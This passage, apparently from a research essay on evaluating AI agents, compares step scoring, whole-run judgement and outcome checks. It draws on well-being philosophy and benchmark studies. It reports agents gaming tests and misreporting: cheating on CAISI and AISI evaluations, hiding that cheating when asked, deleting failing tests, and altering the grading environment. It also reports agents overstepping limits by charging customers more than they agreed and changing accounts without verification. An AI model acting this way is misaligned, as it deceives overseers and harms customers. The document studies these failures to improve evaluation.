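Many step scores measure progress, meaning how much a step raises or lowers the chance of success. The total of these scores does not measure the agent's conduct.

Let V₀ be the chance of success before the first step and V₁, V₂ and so on the chance after each step. When the run is over there is no more uncertainty, so Vₙ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the score for each step is the change in this chance, the scores for the run add up to

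(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀.

All the values in between cancel, leaving only the outcome minus the initial chance.

Suppose that agents succeed at the kettle refund 80% of the time. In run A, the chance of success climbs steadily from 0.8 to 1, so the step scores add up to 0.2. In run B, it drops to 0.5 while the agent is looking at the wrong order and then climbs to 1, for a total of −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. In run C, it reaches 0.98 by step 9 and falls to 0 at step 10, for a total of 0.18 − 0.98 = −0.8. A and B tie and C comes last, which is also how an outcome score would rank them. Dividing each total by the number of steps would only make the score depend on the run's length as well.

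The separate scores are still informative. They show that run C was going well until step 10, and they can tell a training algorithm which actions to encourage. *AttnSR* (2026) illustrates how much this can matter even when the outcome determines the total. It hands out extra rewards to the steps before the last one, and their sum is

0.25 × confidence × (outcome − running average of outcomes),

where the confidence lies between 0 and 1. The sum therefore never exceeds 0.25 in size, however long the run. The method divides it among the steps according to the agent's attention, the weights that show how strongly a model draws on earlier text as it writes. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%. Dividing the reward by position in the run instead reached only 92.3%.

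Such rewards would be useless as a record of conduct, though, because no step can receive a negative reward in a run that does better than average. The agent in run A would receive either no reward or a small positive one for skipping the eligibility check.

For the total to reflect conduct, the step scores have to include something besides progress. Suppose the reviewer also subtracts a penalty k for each broken rule. The total becomes

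Vₙ − V₀ − (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ),

and everything it contains about conduct is in the penalties. An evaluator might as well report the outcome and the penalties side by side, which would spare readers from having to disentangle them.

### When moments may be added

Economists and psychologists have asked whether scores for separate moments of pleasure and pain may be added at all. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) start from a record of how good or bad a person feels at each moment of an episode, such as a medical procedure, and ask when the total value of the episode is a sum over its moments. Their theory concerns what the total ought to be, and they report experiments in which people looking back on an episode rated it quite differently.

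The theory has three main conditions. A period that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant adds nothing to the total. Making a moment better never makes the total worse. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after it. This last condition implies that the parts can be valued independently of each other, a property called separability.

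Given a technical assumption about continuity, Kahneman and colleagues prove that the conditions hold exactly when there is a function v, with v(0) = 0, that never decreases as the moment gets better, and the total ranks episodes by the sum of v over time. For a run with step scores s₁ to sₙ, the corresponding total is

v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(sₙ).

The order of the moments therefore makes no difference. Kahneman and colleagues defend this time neutrality by arguing that the total value of an experience is not tied to any particular point in time, so no moment is nearer to it than another.

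Most of the rules in the table break at least one condition. Adding a neutral step, scored 0, lowers a positive mean. If the rule takes the minimum, improving any step except the worst doesn't change the result. Recency weights make the total depend on the order of the steps, and with Shil and Samui's slope term, improving a step can lower the total.

The sum meets all the conditions if a neutral step scores 0. In the refund example an ordinary sound step scores 0.9, which is why padding raised the score. Wan and colleagues give 0 to a step that is on the correct path and otherwise unremarkable. If they added their step scores instead of averaging them, harmless padding would add nothing, and a serious fault would lower the total by the same amount in a run of any length.

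The product passes too, as long as no score is 0, because ranking runs by the product of their scores is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of those scores. A perfect step adds log 1 = 0 to that sum, and every other step lowers it.

For an agent's steps, meeting the neutral-point condition is mostly a matter of writing the scoring instructions well. Time neutrality is plausible for conduct, since reading a customer's private messages without permission is no worse at step 9 than at step 4. An evaluator forecasting how a conversation will continue has a better reason to give recent turns more weight.

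Separability is the difficult condition because the value of a step can depend on what happened earlier. A refund at step 10, for example, is proper after an eligibility check and a violation without one. Kahneman and colleagues face the same difficulty with activities. Whether a strenuous walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They add up feelings rather than activities, because how the walk feels already reflects the tennis.

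Agents' steps have no such built-in measure, so the reviewer has to supply one by scoring each step in light of the others. Wan and colleagues' judge does this by classifying steps from a timeline of the entire run. Adding the scores is then defensible, but the reviewer has had to consider the whole run to score each step.

Even if all the conditions hold, the evaluator still has to choose the function v. If 0.9 is neutral and only shortfalls count, run A has one shortfall of 0.8, run C has one of 0.7, and run B has four of 0.4 and three of 0.2. If v leaves the shortfalls unchanged, the totals are 0.8 for A, 2.2 for B and 0.7 for C, and run B is the worst. If v cubes them, so that large faults weigh much more than small ones, the totals are about 0.51 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.34 for C, and run B is the best. Both versions satisfy the theorem, so the shop has to decide for itself how many wrong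 turns are as bad as one skipped check.

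## The case for one judgement of the whole run

Wrong turns are hard to weigh against skipped checks, partly because the harm in a wrong turn depends on the rest of the run. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of customer records. This is ordinary tidying if the agent made a backup five steps earlier, but without a backup it may have destroyed the records for good. A reviewer who sees only the deletion can't tell whether it did any harm. People who favour whole-run judgements therefore conclude that someone should read the whole run and judge it as one piece of work.

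### Steps in context

Researchers who build judges for single steps already allow for context. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies how agents that operate computers recover from mistakes. Its instructions for an error-detecting model include a warning that an action can look wrong in isolation but be correct in context, such as scrolling to find an element. *DENSE* (2026) gives a model judge the complete run in a single request. The judge labels every action by what it contributed to the whole run, so an action that looked reasonable at the time can get a poor label because a later one undid it. The judge doesn't have access to the external check of the result, so it bases its labels only on the transcript.

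Later steps also determine how serious an error was. *AgentAtlas* (2026) defines a run's critical step as the agent's first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. Opening the wrong order in run B would fit that definition only if the agent could not recover from it. *ParaRecover* (2026), a test of whether agents can find and repair errors, treats an error confined to the preceding round of work as easier than one that has spread through later rounds and combined with new mistakes. An agent that catches an error late has to work out which of its later conclusions depend on it.

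A good recovery has several parts, and an agent may manage only some of them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an agent takes over a computer task that already contains a mistake, and a model judge reads its reasoning for signs that it has recognised a problem in the earlier work. Deciding to redo that work out of suspicion counts, but general caution does not. The agent in run B would probably meet a similar standard when it notices that the items do not match. It then goes back and repairs the error, but never reports it. The missing report hardly matters if the agent only looked at the older order, but it would matter a great deal if the agent had changed something there.

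Evaluators disagree about whether repairing an error cancels it. *ROSS* (2026), a method for choosing which parts of an agent's own runs to train it on, still counts a confirmed error if the agent later succeeds, but does not treat a reasonable attempt to find something out as a fault, even if it fails. This strictness makes sense in training, where a model could learn to imitate the error along with the repair. A shop choosing an agent has more reason to give credit for the repair, since every agent will make some mistakes and the shop needs one that corrects them.

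### Faults that belong to no single step

Some faults have no obvious place in the transcript. The reviewer of run A marked down step 4, where the agent should have checked eligibility, but the agent could still have checked it at any point up to step 9. The omission became a violation only when the agent issued the refund, and that step got 0.9. *ROSS* has a separate category for omissions because a missing action leaves no text to mark as wrong.

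A reviewer who scores each step in isolation doesn't compare steps, and so can miss contradictions between them. An agent might tell a customer at step 3 that returns are free and then charge for postage at step 90, and each step could look fine by itself. A run of 10 steps contains 45 pairs of steps that could contradict each other, and the 554 tool calls of the research run described earlier make 153,181 pairs.

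Drift is more gradual. An agent asked to fix one bug may rewrite a function, then the functions that call it, then the tests. Each change makes sense given the one before, but the user ends up with something they didn't ask for. A final report can likewise mislead without saying anything false. For example, it may say that all tests pass when they pass only because the agent deleted the failing ones forty steps earlier.

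A step judge that has read the full transcript can detect all of these, but it then has to assign them to particular steps, and the choice is often arbitrary. If it marks down both steps in a contradiction, a summed score counts the fault twice.

### Velleman's two lives

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that it is not. He imagines two lives, one that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins happily and ends in misery. Every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal, yet most people would probably call the improving life better. Velleman claims only that this view is reasonable, which is enough for his argument because simple addition would rule it out from the start.

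Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on how its events are connected, and that the timing of good moments matters little by itself. A politician offered ten years of success, with no other details, would probably not mind whether they came in their thirties or their fifties. But suppose years of political struggle end either in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement. Even if both endings are equally pleasant, the victory rewards the struggle while the lottery win makes it pointless. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) calls this a narrative relation, in which a later event affects the significance of an earlier one and so limits what people can truthfully say in evaluating it. Velleman concludes that no formula applied to momentary scores can yield the value of a life, even if it weights them, accounts for their order or adds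 a bonus for improvement.

The same thing can happen in a refund run. In run B, the agent notices its mistake and recovers. In a hypothetical variant, it notices nothing, but the customer happens to write again with the right order number. If the reviewer scores each step only on whether it was sensible given the information at hand, the two runs could get the same ten scores in the same order. Every aggregation rule would then give them the same overall score, but a reviewer who read both transcripts would have good reason to prefer run B.

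This supports whole-run judgement only if Velleman has correctly explained why the improving life seems better. Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?* describes rival explanations. Some philosophers hold that improvement is good in itself, and Fletcher proposes that the end of a life counts for more than any other point. A formula can express the first view with a slope term and the second with extra weight on the last steps, so neither view requires reading the run as a whole.

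Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, gives a reason to side with Velleman on this point. Dorsey considers two people who spend their lives attached to machines that produce bare pleasure, rising for one and falling for the other, with equal totals. He finds it implausible that the order could matter, because neither life contains projects or goals that would connect its moments. If that is right, an upward trend has no value of its own but is usually a sign of something valuable, and an evaluator who rewards rising step scores is rewarding that sign.

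### The additive reply and its cost

Dorsey still thinks the values of moments can be added up, because each moment's value can reflect its relations to the past and the future. For example, winning the Heisman Trophy, the award for the outstanding player in American college football, is worth more to someone who trained for years than to someone who wanders into the ceremony and is handed it. Dorsey points out that totals calculated this way would rank lives just as Velleman's view does. Similarly, a judge could give the deletion one score if there was a backup and another if there wasn't.

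Kahneman and colleagues do something similar when they add up feelings instead of activities, and their separability condition has drawn criticism. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) gives the example of a man who plays football and drinks a beer. If he plays first, he rates the match 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the match −3, because he is running on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

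The example shows that order matters, but both totals are still sums. It is a reason not to fix the score for each event in advance, for instance by deciding always to deduct 0.4 for opening the wrong record.

Mitrouchev suggests that separability holds only for episodes far enough apart in time that neither affects how the other feels, such as a match one week and a beer the next. That is plausible for pleasures, which fade, but a gap in time does less to separate an agent's steps, because a deleted file is still missing a thousand steps later.

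Brown identifies a greater problem in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*. The reply works only if a moment's value depends on later events as well as earlier ones, so nobody can know that value until the life is over. If a trophy winner lets the triumph go to their head and loses all their friends a year later, the additive view implies that they may have been less well off at the moment of winning than they seemed, which Brown finds implausible.

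A monitor has to decide at step 4 whether to halt run B, before the agent has noticed its mistake. The monitor can wait and lose the chance to intervene, or give a provisional score and revise it later. Either way, step scoring is somewhat less useful as a live safeguard.

In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman (2022) try to add up the values of individual moments without using hindsight to set those values. They value each moment for what it contains, how it looks in light of the past, and what one could expect of the future at that point, much as investors price investments on expected success. Suppose that opening the wrong order deserves a score of 0.8 if the agent later notices and 0.1 if it doesn't, and that agents notice 70% of the time. The step then gets its expected score, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, whether or not the agent goes on to notice.

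Hersch and Weltman accept that their method can't capture how an unpredictable fluke affects the value of a life. For judging conduct, this looks more like a strength. Deleting files without a backup is reckless even if nobody ever needs them, and skipping the eligibility check is a fault even though the order was eligible. But the judge needs a good estimate of what usually follows each kind of step, and an agent that recovers gets credit only starting at the step where it recovers.

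### How reviewers judge a whole run

The simplest method is an overall rating. *DynSTEER* (2026), which proposes scoring runs in stages, uses one for comparison. On a set of programming tasks, a language model receives the task, the full transcript, the final code change and the test result, and returns one score from 0 to 100. Because the model receives the test result, a high score could reflect careful debugging or just the passing tests, and the number doesn't show which. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked well, beyond the fact that it succeeded.

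A rubric shows the reasons for an overall rating by dividing it into several questions about the whole run. *SWE-TRACE* grades the full run on each criterion and adds up the weighted grades. The judge in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* receives one criterion per request, along with the action history and screenshots in chronological order. Adding up rubric grades is again a sum, but over questions instead of steps. In a weighted sum, good communication adds the same amount whether or not the agent paid the right person, so a shop may still want a gate for correct payment.

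Reviewers can also compare two runs of the same task and say which is better. *SWE-TRACE* uses such preferences to train its scoring model, which can then distinguish between runs with the same outcome. If two attempts to fix a bug both fail, it can give a higher score to the one that got closer to the faulty code. Reviewers who compare runs don't have to choose a number, but the better of two runs may still be unacceptable. Covering a large test also takes many comparisons. *SWE-Marathon* has 65 runs of each task, or 2,080 possible pairs.

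A model judge has to read the transcript to reach any of these verdicts. *DENSE* gives the judge everything in one request, so both halves of a contradiction are in its input. But the research run has 13 million tokens, far more than most models can take in at once. For long histories, *ROSS* assigns the judge a limited group of steps at a time and keeps the complete history available as evidence.

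Another option is to give the judge tools for searching the transcript and opening the passages it finds. Such a judge could list every call that looks up an order to settle whether the agent in run A ever checked eligibility. It is less likely to find an unsuspected contradiction, because it needs something specific to search for. If it opens only a few passages, its verdict is not really a judgement of the whole run.

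### Would a reviewer prefer run B to run A?

A reviewer who prefers B can argue that B based its refund on a check, while A's refund was right by luck. In Velleman's terms, B's success was earned and A's was a windfall. B's early mistakes did no harm, as far as we can tell from the example, and the agent caught them without help. The agent in run A never realised that anything was missing, and it would probably have refunded an ineligible order too.

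The opposing reviewer can start from the rule in *ROSS* and argue that B's later success does not undo its early mistakes. If the older order had belonged to another customer, the agent would have seen private details, and no later repair could change that. People may also prefer B simply because recovery makes a more satisfying story than routine work with a gap in it. In training, too much credit for recovery would reward an agent for starting badly, as the slope term does.

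A rubric shows how much of this disagreement is about weights. Suppose the shop's rubric gives a weight of 0.4 to whether the refund was correct, 0.4 to whether the agent made the required checks, and 0.2 to whether it avoided misssteps along the way.

| Run | Correct refund | Required checks | No wrong turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

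B stays ahead of A unless the shop gives clean work more than 1⅔ times the weight of the required checks. That weighting would be odd for a business that handles money, so the case for B is fairly strong. It would be weaker if B's wrong turns had involved payments instead of searches.

A and C tie only because the shop gave the refund and the checks equal weight. A reviewer concerned with conduct could put C above A, since C's agent followed every rule and made one slip, whereas A's agent left out a safeguard. One concerned with the customer's money would put C last. C's final message counts further against it, because it is true but includes nothing that would alert the shop to the overpayment.

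## Whether a good outcome shows that the run was well conducted

Run A gets full marks for its outcome even though the agent skipped a required check. Such runs are too common for evaluators to ignore. Researchers who have reread successful runs find broken rules in many of them, though the share varies widely depending on which rules they count.

### Successes that conceal violations

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three models on τ-bench, the customer service test that scores a run mainly by the final state of the database. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each retail and airline task four times, while GPT-4.1 played the customer. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the company's policy, information about the correct solution and the full transcript, and checked whether

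- the agent's actions followed the policy,
- the agent described the policy correctly,
- the agent's claims about its own actions were true,
- the prices, dates and other details it gave matched what its tools had returned,
- the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and
- the agent answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't.

A run scores 1 or 0 on each of six checks. Cao and colleagues multiply the outcome score by all six results, so a successful run that fails even one check is counted as a failure. They call such a success "corrupt".

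| Domain | Model | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail | Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail | Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline | Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline | Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

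Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. When only successes without a violation counted, the share of tasks that a model got right in all four attempts (pass^4) fell to between 2% and 24%. The ranking in retail also changed, because Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi overall but Kimi had more successes without a violation.

In one airline case, a customer asked Mistral to upgrade a ticket. The agent quoted a price difference of $69 without looking up the new fare, and the customer agreed to pay that amount from a gift card. The agent then made the change, which cost $209, without the customer's agreement to the higher price. The run still got full marks because the database ended up exactly as the benchmark expected. Cao and colleagues also fault the agent for giving the original price as $131 when the booking showed a payment of $161. They may be wrong about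 that, since the new fare was $340 and the $209 charge equals $340 − $131.

Cao and colleagues reread all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 as corrupt. Without the other seven, the corrupt share falls only slightly, to 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 74% for Mistral, so the judge's false alarms don't explain the result. But rereading flagged runs cannot show how many violations the judge missed. Missed violations matter most for GPT-5's figures, because GPT-5 was also the judge.

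Some of the faults were in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking, which the policy permits. The customer accepted, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. GPT-5 got full marks only because of this, since the benchmark would have given a 0 for any change to the database. On the same task, Mistral agreed to the forbidden cancellation and also got full marks, because the conversation ended before it acted.

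The gate also treats all violations as equally serious. An agent that misstates the baggage allowance fails just like one that charges $140 more than the customer agreed to. So 27–78% is the share of successes with at least one violation, and the share that would have harmed a customer is probably smaller.

### How the list of rules changes the count

Checking a run against more rules tends to produce a higher count of violations. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. For one airline run, it extracted 104 rules about the agent's replies and the order of its work. They applied it to 424 runs from τ²-Bench. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

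Most of the violations broke one formal rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke it 449 times, out of 723 violations in its 140 runs. As Sharma and colleagues word it, this happened in 128 of those runs. Only 12 runs were then free of it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs, or 79%, must have broken this rule. How far the 83% would fall without the rule depends on how the other 274 violations are spread over the runs.

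The fault is a breach of an explicit instruction, but it rarely matters to a customer. Counting it also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-4.1 committed it 29 times and o4-mini never did, which makes o4-mini the best of the three by this measure, but o4-mini was also the only one that changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity, which it did seven times. A shop would presumably accept hundreds of badly timed messages to avoid one unverified account change.

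Some of the standards come from AgentPex itself. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost marks for not looking them up again afterwards, a step from a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the same rule can appear in two of the tool's lists, so that one mistake counts twice.

A long list of rules also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. People checked 13 violations that the judge had reported under one set of rules and found no false alarms, but with so few cases, the true share of false alarms could still be about 20%. Even a much lower error rate adds up over 104 rules, as it does over the steps of a long run.

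Weighting the requirements can separate serious breaches from trivial ones, but someone has to choose the weights. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) scored research agents against a checklist for each task. One task asked how many points drivers over 28 had scored in a Formula One race. GPT-4.1 found the right answer and met 11 of the 12 requirements, but added up the points itself instead of running code. Its compliance score was 92 out of 100 with equal weights and 84 with the weights the researchers chose. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong, much like the agent in run C.

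A violation rate is hard to interpret without a list of the rules it covers. Separate counts for each rule are more useful, because a shop can then ignore badly timed messages and look at skipped identity checks.

### Results obtained by cheating

An agent can also reach the required end state in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had used a language-model tool to search its old transcripts for such runs. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built the task. The model need not have broken a stated rule. *Background*, from NIST, the government agency that houses CAISI, explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement.

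CAISI distinguishes between finding the answer and exploiting a gap in the check. In SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix and read how someone else had fixed it. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a particular security flaw. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The run passed because the check tested only whether the server was down.

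Successful cheating was uncommon. CAISI found it in 4.8% of runs on its internal version of CVE-Bench, 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% and 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified for the two kinds of cheating. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some cases. They are also percentages of all runs, and the percentages of successful runs would be higher. If agents succeeded in 20% of the CVE-Bench runs, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of those successes.

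NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves success, and none of the guesses worked. An outcome score gives these runs a 0, which is correct if the evaluator wants to measure skill. An evaluator interested in conduct would want to know about the guessing.

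Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in newer models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal the cheating, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

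Cheating can affect an evaluation far more than the CAISI percentages suggest. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. From the same set of runs, METR got about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) when it left out the attempts that involved cheating. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement.

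### Success by persistence

Other successful runs break no rule but waste effort. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation websites that record what each click accomplishes, and worked out a short correct route for each of 1,800 tasks. One task was to put two products in a shopping cart and then remove one, which takes nine actions. An agent called Fara took thirteen. After adding the first product, it combined the two product names in its searches, found nothing, went back to the home page and found the second product by searching for a category. Chung and colleagues use this run to distinguish efficient success from "success-by-persistence".

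An outcome score doesn't show whether a successful run was efficient. *RideWay* (2026), a test of how efficiently agents use tools, found successful runs with many unnecessary tool calls, others with many unnecessary turns of conversation, and some with both. All of them got the same score. The extra steps matter to a shop that pays for each call, or whose customers have to answer the extra questions.

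A reviewer who marked agents down for long runs would often be penalising them for being careful. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agents on 416 programming tasks that some of them solved and others did not. On the same task, successful agents took 44.0 steps on average and unsuccessful ones 39.6. Strong agents also spent 35–37% of their steps checking their work, compared with 12–19% for weak ones.

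Short runs can be just as hard to judge. In one of Chung and colleagues' tasks, several similar emails come from the same sender, and the agent has to star the one that mentions a certain project. In the reference route, the agent opens each candidate, taking seven actions in all. One agent searched for the project's name and starred the right email without opening any. Chung and colleagues say that this agent did not have enough information. That seems harsh if the search covers the text of the emails, because it would already have checked which ones mention the project. A reviewer has to know how the search works to decide whether the agent was careless.

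### Sound runs marked as failures

Outcome checks also reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong. Two model judges reviewed all the transcripts, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed.

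In 16 of these runs, the agent completed the task but the check rejected its work. WebArena, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. In the other seven runs, the agent couldn't have succeeded. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The error rate depended on the kind of check. WebArena, which relies partly on matching text, wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs. WorkArena checks records in business software, and Dong and colleagues found no errors in its 24 verdicts. That fits the claim that database checks are more reliable, although 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

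These errors can noticeably lower a recorded success rate. Suppose an agent has a recorded success rate of 40%, and 10.7% of its recorded failures (16 of 150) are really successes. Its true success rate is then about 46%, provided that all its recorded successes are genuine. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they can't say whether the recorded successes are genuine.

Tests of computer code have both rejected valid solutions and accepted wrong ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this happened with SWE-bench. Developers who screened 1,699 of its tasks flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks kept after the screening, yet a later audit found 26 whose tests accepted wrong patches. That is 5.2% of the tasks, but not necessarily 5.2% of the passes, since a lax test affects the score only when an agent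 submits a wrong patch that the test accepts. An exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, because the official checks ran in an environment that the agent could alter.

A faulty benchmark doesn't always produce wrong verdicts. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical test in which a tool reports adding an entry to a patient's record but writes nothing. The grader accepts this report as evidence, so its score can show that the agent composed the right entry, but not that the record changed. Replaying ten reference solutions, five for this defect and five for another, changed no verdict. No verdict could have changed for the clinical defect, because the reference solutions use the same broken tool as the agents.

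Sometimes an agent fails because it was cautious. In one of Chung and colleagues' tasks, Fara had to book the cheapest suitable flat. It found the right one, went to the payment page and stopped, because its developers had trained it not to enter personal and payment details. The benchmark recorded a failure. Chung and colleagues propose a "Safe Pass" for such runs. Reporting this separately from task success makes sense, because a customer who wanted the flat would still not have it.

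### Can the end-state check cover every rule?

Defenders of outcome scores can reply that all these errors come from badly written checks, and that the evaluator should build any rule that matters into the check on the end state. The reference number suggested earlier for the shop's eligibility checks is one example.

Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, has a language model write checks for tasks that lack them. When comparing the database before and after the run can settle whether a requirement was met, Veritas relies on that comparison over the agent's own account in the transcript. It uses the transcript only for what the database cannot show, including whether the agent followed important rules such as getting the customer's confirmation before a refund. Zhang and colleagues point out that such rules often appear only in company policy, so whoever writes the check has to know to look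 for them there.

The skipped check in run A shows where the principle fails. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages, and only writes change the environment. Checking eligibility is a read, so if another agent checks the same order and then issues the same refund, its run ends in the same state as run A. Any score that depends only on the end state must therefore be the same for both runs.

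The shop can avoid this problem by recording every read in a log that counts as part of the end state. But such a log is a partial transcript, and scoring it is close to scoring steps. It also shows only that the agent looked something up, not whether it used the result. In another of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, and then passed the customer to a human colleague with a note that said "Gold member". A log would have shown the lookup, and the database was unchanged, as the benchmark required.

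A better reply is to test the agent on orders where the check matters. An agent that skips the check will eventually refund an ineligible order, and the outcome score will show the error. If it skips the check 30% of the time and issues the refund whenever it does, testing it on five ineligible orders gives an 83% chance of detecting the problem at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). For predicting how an agent will behave, this may be better evidence than a transcript, because it measures the harm directly. But the test can't show whether the agent made the check in a particular run. It also has to distinguish a refusal from a promise that the agent had no time to keep, which τ-bench failed to do with Mistral's cancellation.

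The shop could also make consent part of the end state by having the customer confirm the exact amount on a payment page and storing that amount. A charge of $209 would then conflict with a stored amount of $69. But the shop would need a similar change for every other rule it wants to check this way.

The hardest case is when an agent reads private data but doesn't use it. Choosing different test orders won't help, because the reading doesn't change any order's result. A log records that the agent opened another customer's file, but the entry looks the same whether the agent was prying or had made an honest mistake, as in run B. The shop can block access to files that the agent never needs. For files that it sometimes needs, a reviewer has to read the surrounding steps to find out why the agent opened them.

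## Whether single steps can be judged reliably

A reviewer who reads the surrounding steps can still misjudge a step. Testing a reviewer's accuracy requires runs whose wrong steps are already known. People can mark the mistakes in real transcripts, but they may overlook some. Researchers can avoid that problem by inserting mistakes into correct runs.

### Inserting a fault at a known step

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk much like the shop in the refund example. The agent's written procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or pass the case to a person, and then reply. A fixed script follows this procedure without mistakes to produce clean six-step runs. A second program changes one step and replays the run, so every response still comes from the simulated shop. The payment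 tool doesn't enforce the procedure, so it will issue a refund even if nobody has checked eligibility.

The test set has 400 runs, of which 100 are clean. The other 300 contain one fault each, with 50 runs for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged:

- the agent fetches the order a second time instead of reading the policy,
- it looks up the policy for a product code that doesn't exist,
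- it issues the refund without checking eligibility, as in run A, or
- it refunds the wrong amount.

In the other two, the agent stops before it has finished the job, or adds an invented promise to its reply.

The share of faulty runs that a judge flags is called its recall. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall, so Mohammadi also looks at how the judge treats the clean run from which each faulty run was made:

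paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 if it flags faulty and original runs at the same rate, however high its recall.

### Recall without detection

One of the judges was a model with 14 billion parameters (14B), which is small by current standards. When it saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it couldn't have detected the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, because it received exactly the same text for the faulty run and the original. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. It gave the same verdict on both runs in all 151 pairs, so its paired discrimination was zero.

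Its recall depended on which types of request it tended to flag. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent passed on a case because the order was too old, not refundable or someone else's. Recall was therefore high for faults that can occur only when a refund is due. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the same four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was again zero.

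When Mohammadi showed the same model the full transcript and told it to check each step, the model caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. The table gives the results for all six faults.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B model, every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
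| 8B model, every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Program with eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |

(The last column isn't simply the difference between the two before it, because some originals belong to several faulty runs and 49 faulty runs had no original in the test set.)

The model's judgements depended on its instructions as well as the transcript. When Mohammadi gave the 14B model every step but asked it only whether the reply was sound, its paired discrimination on the four hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The model still caught every unchecked or wrong refund, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had skipped the policy.

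### Where the step judge fails

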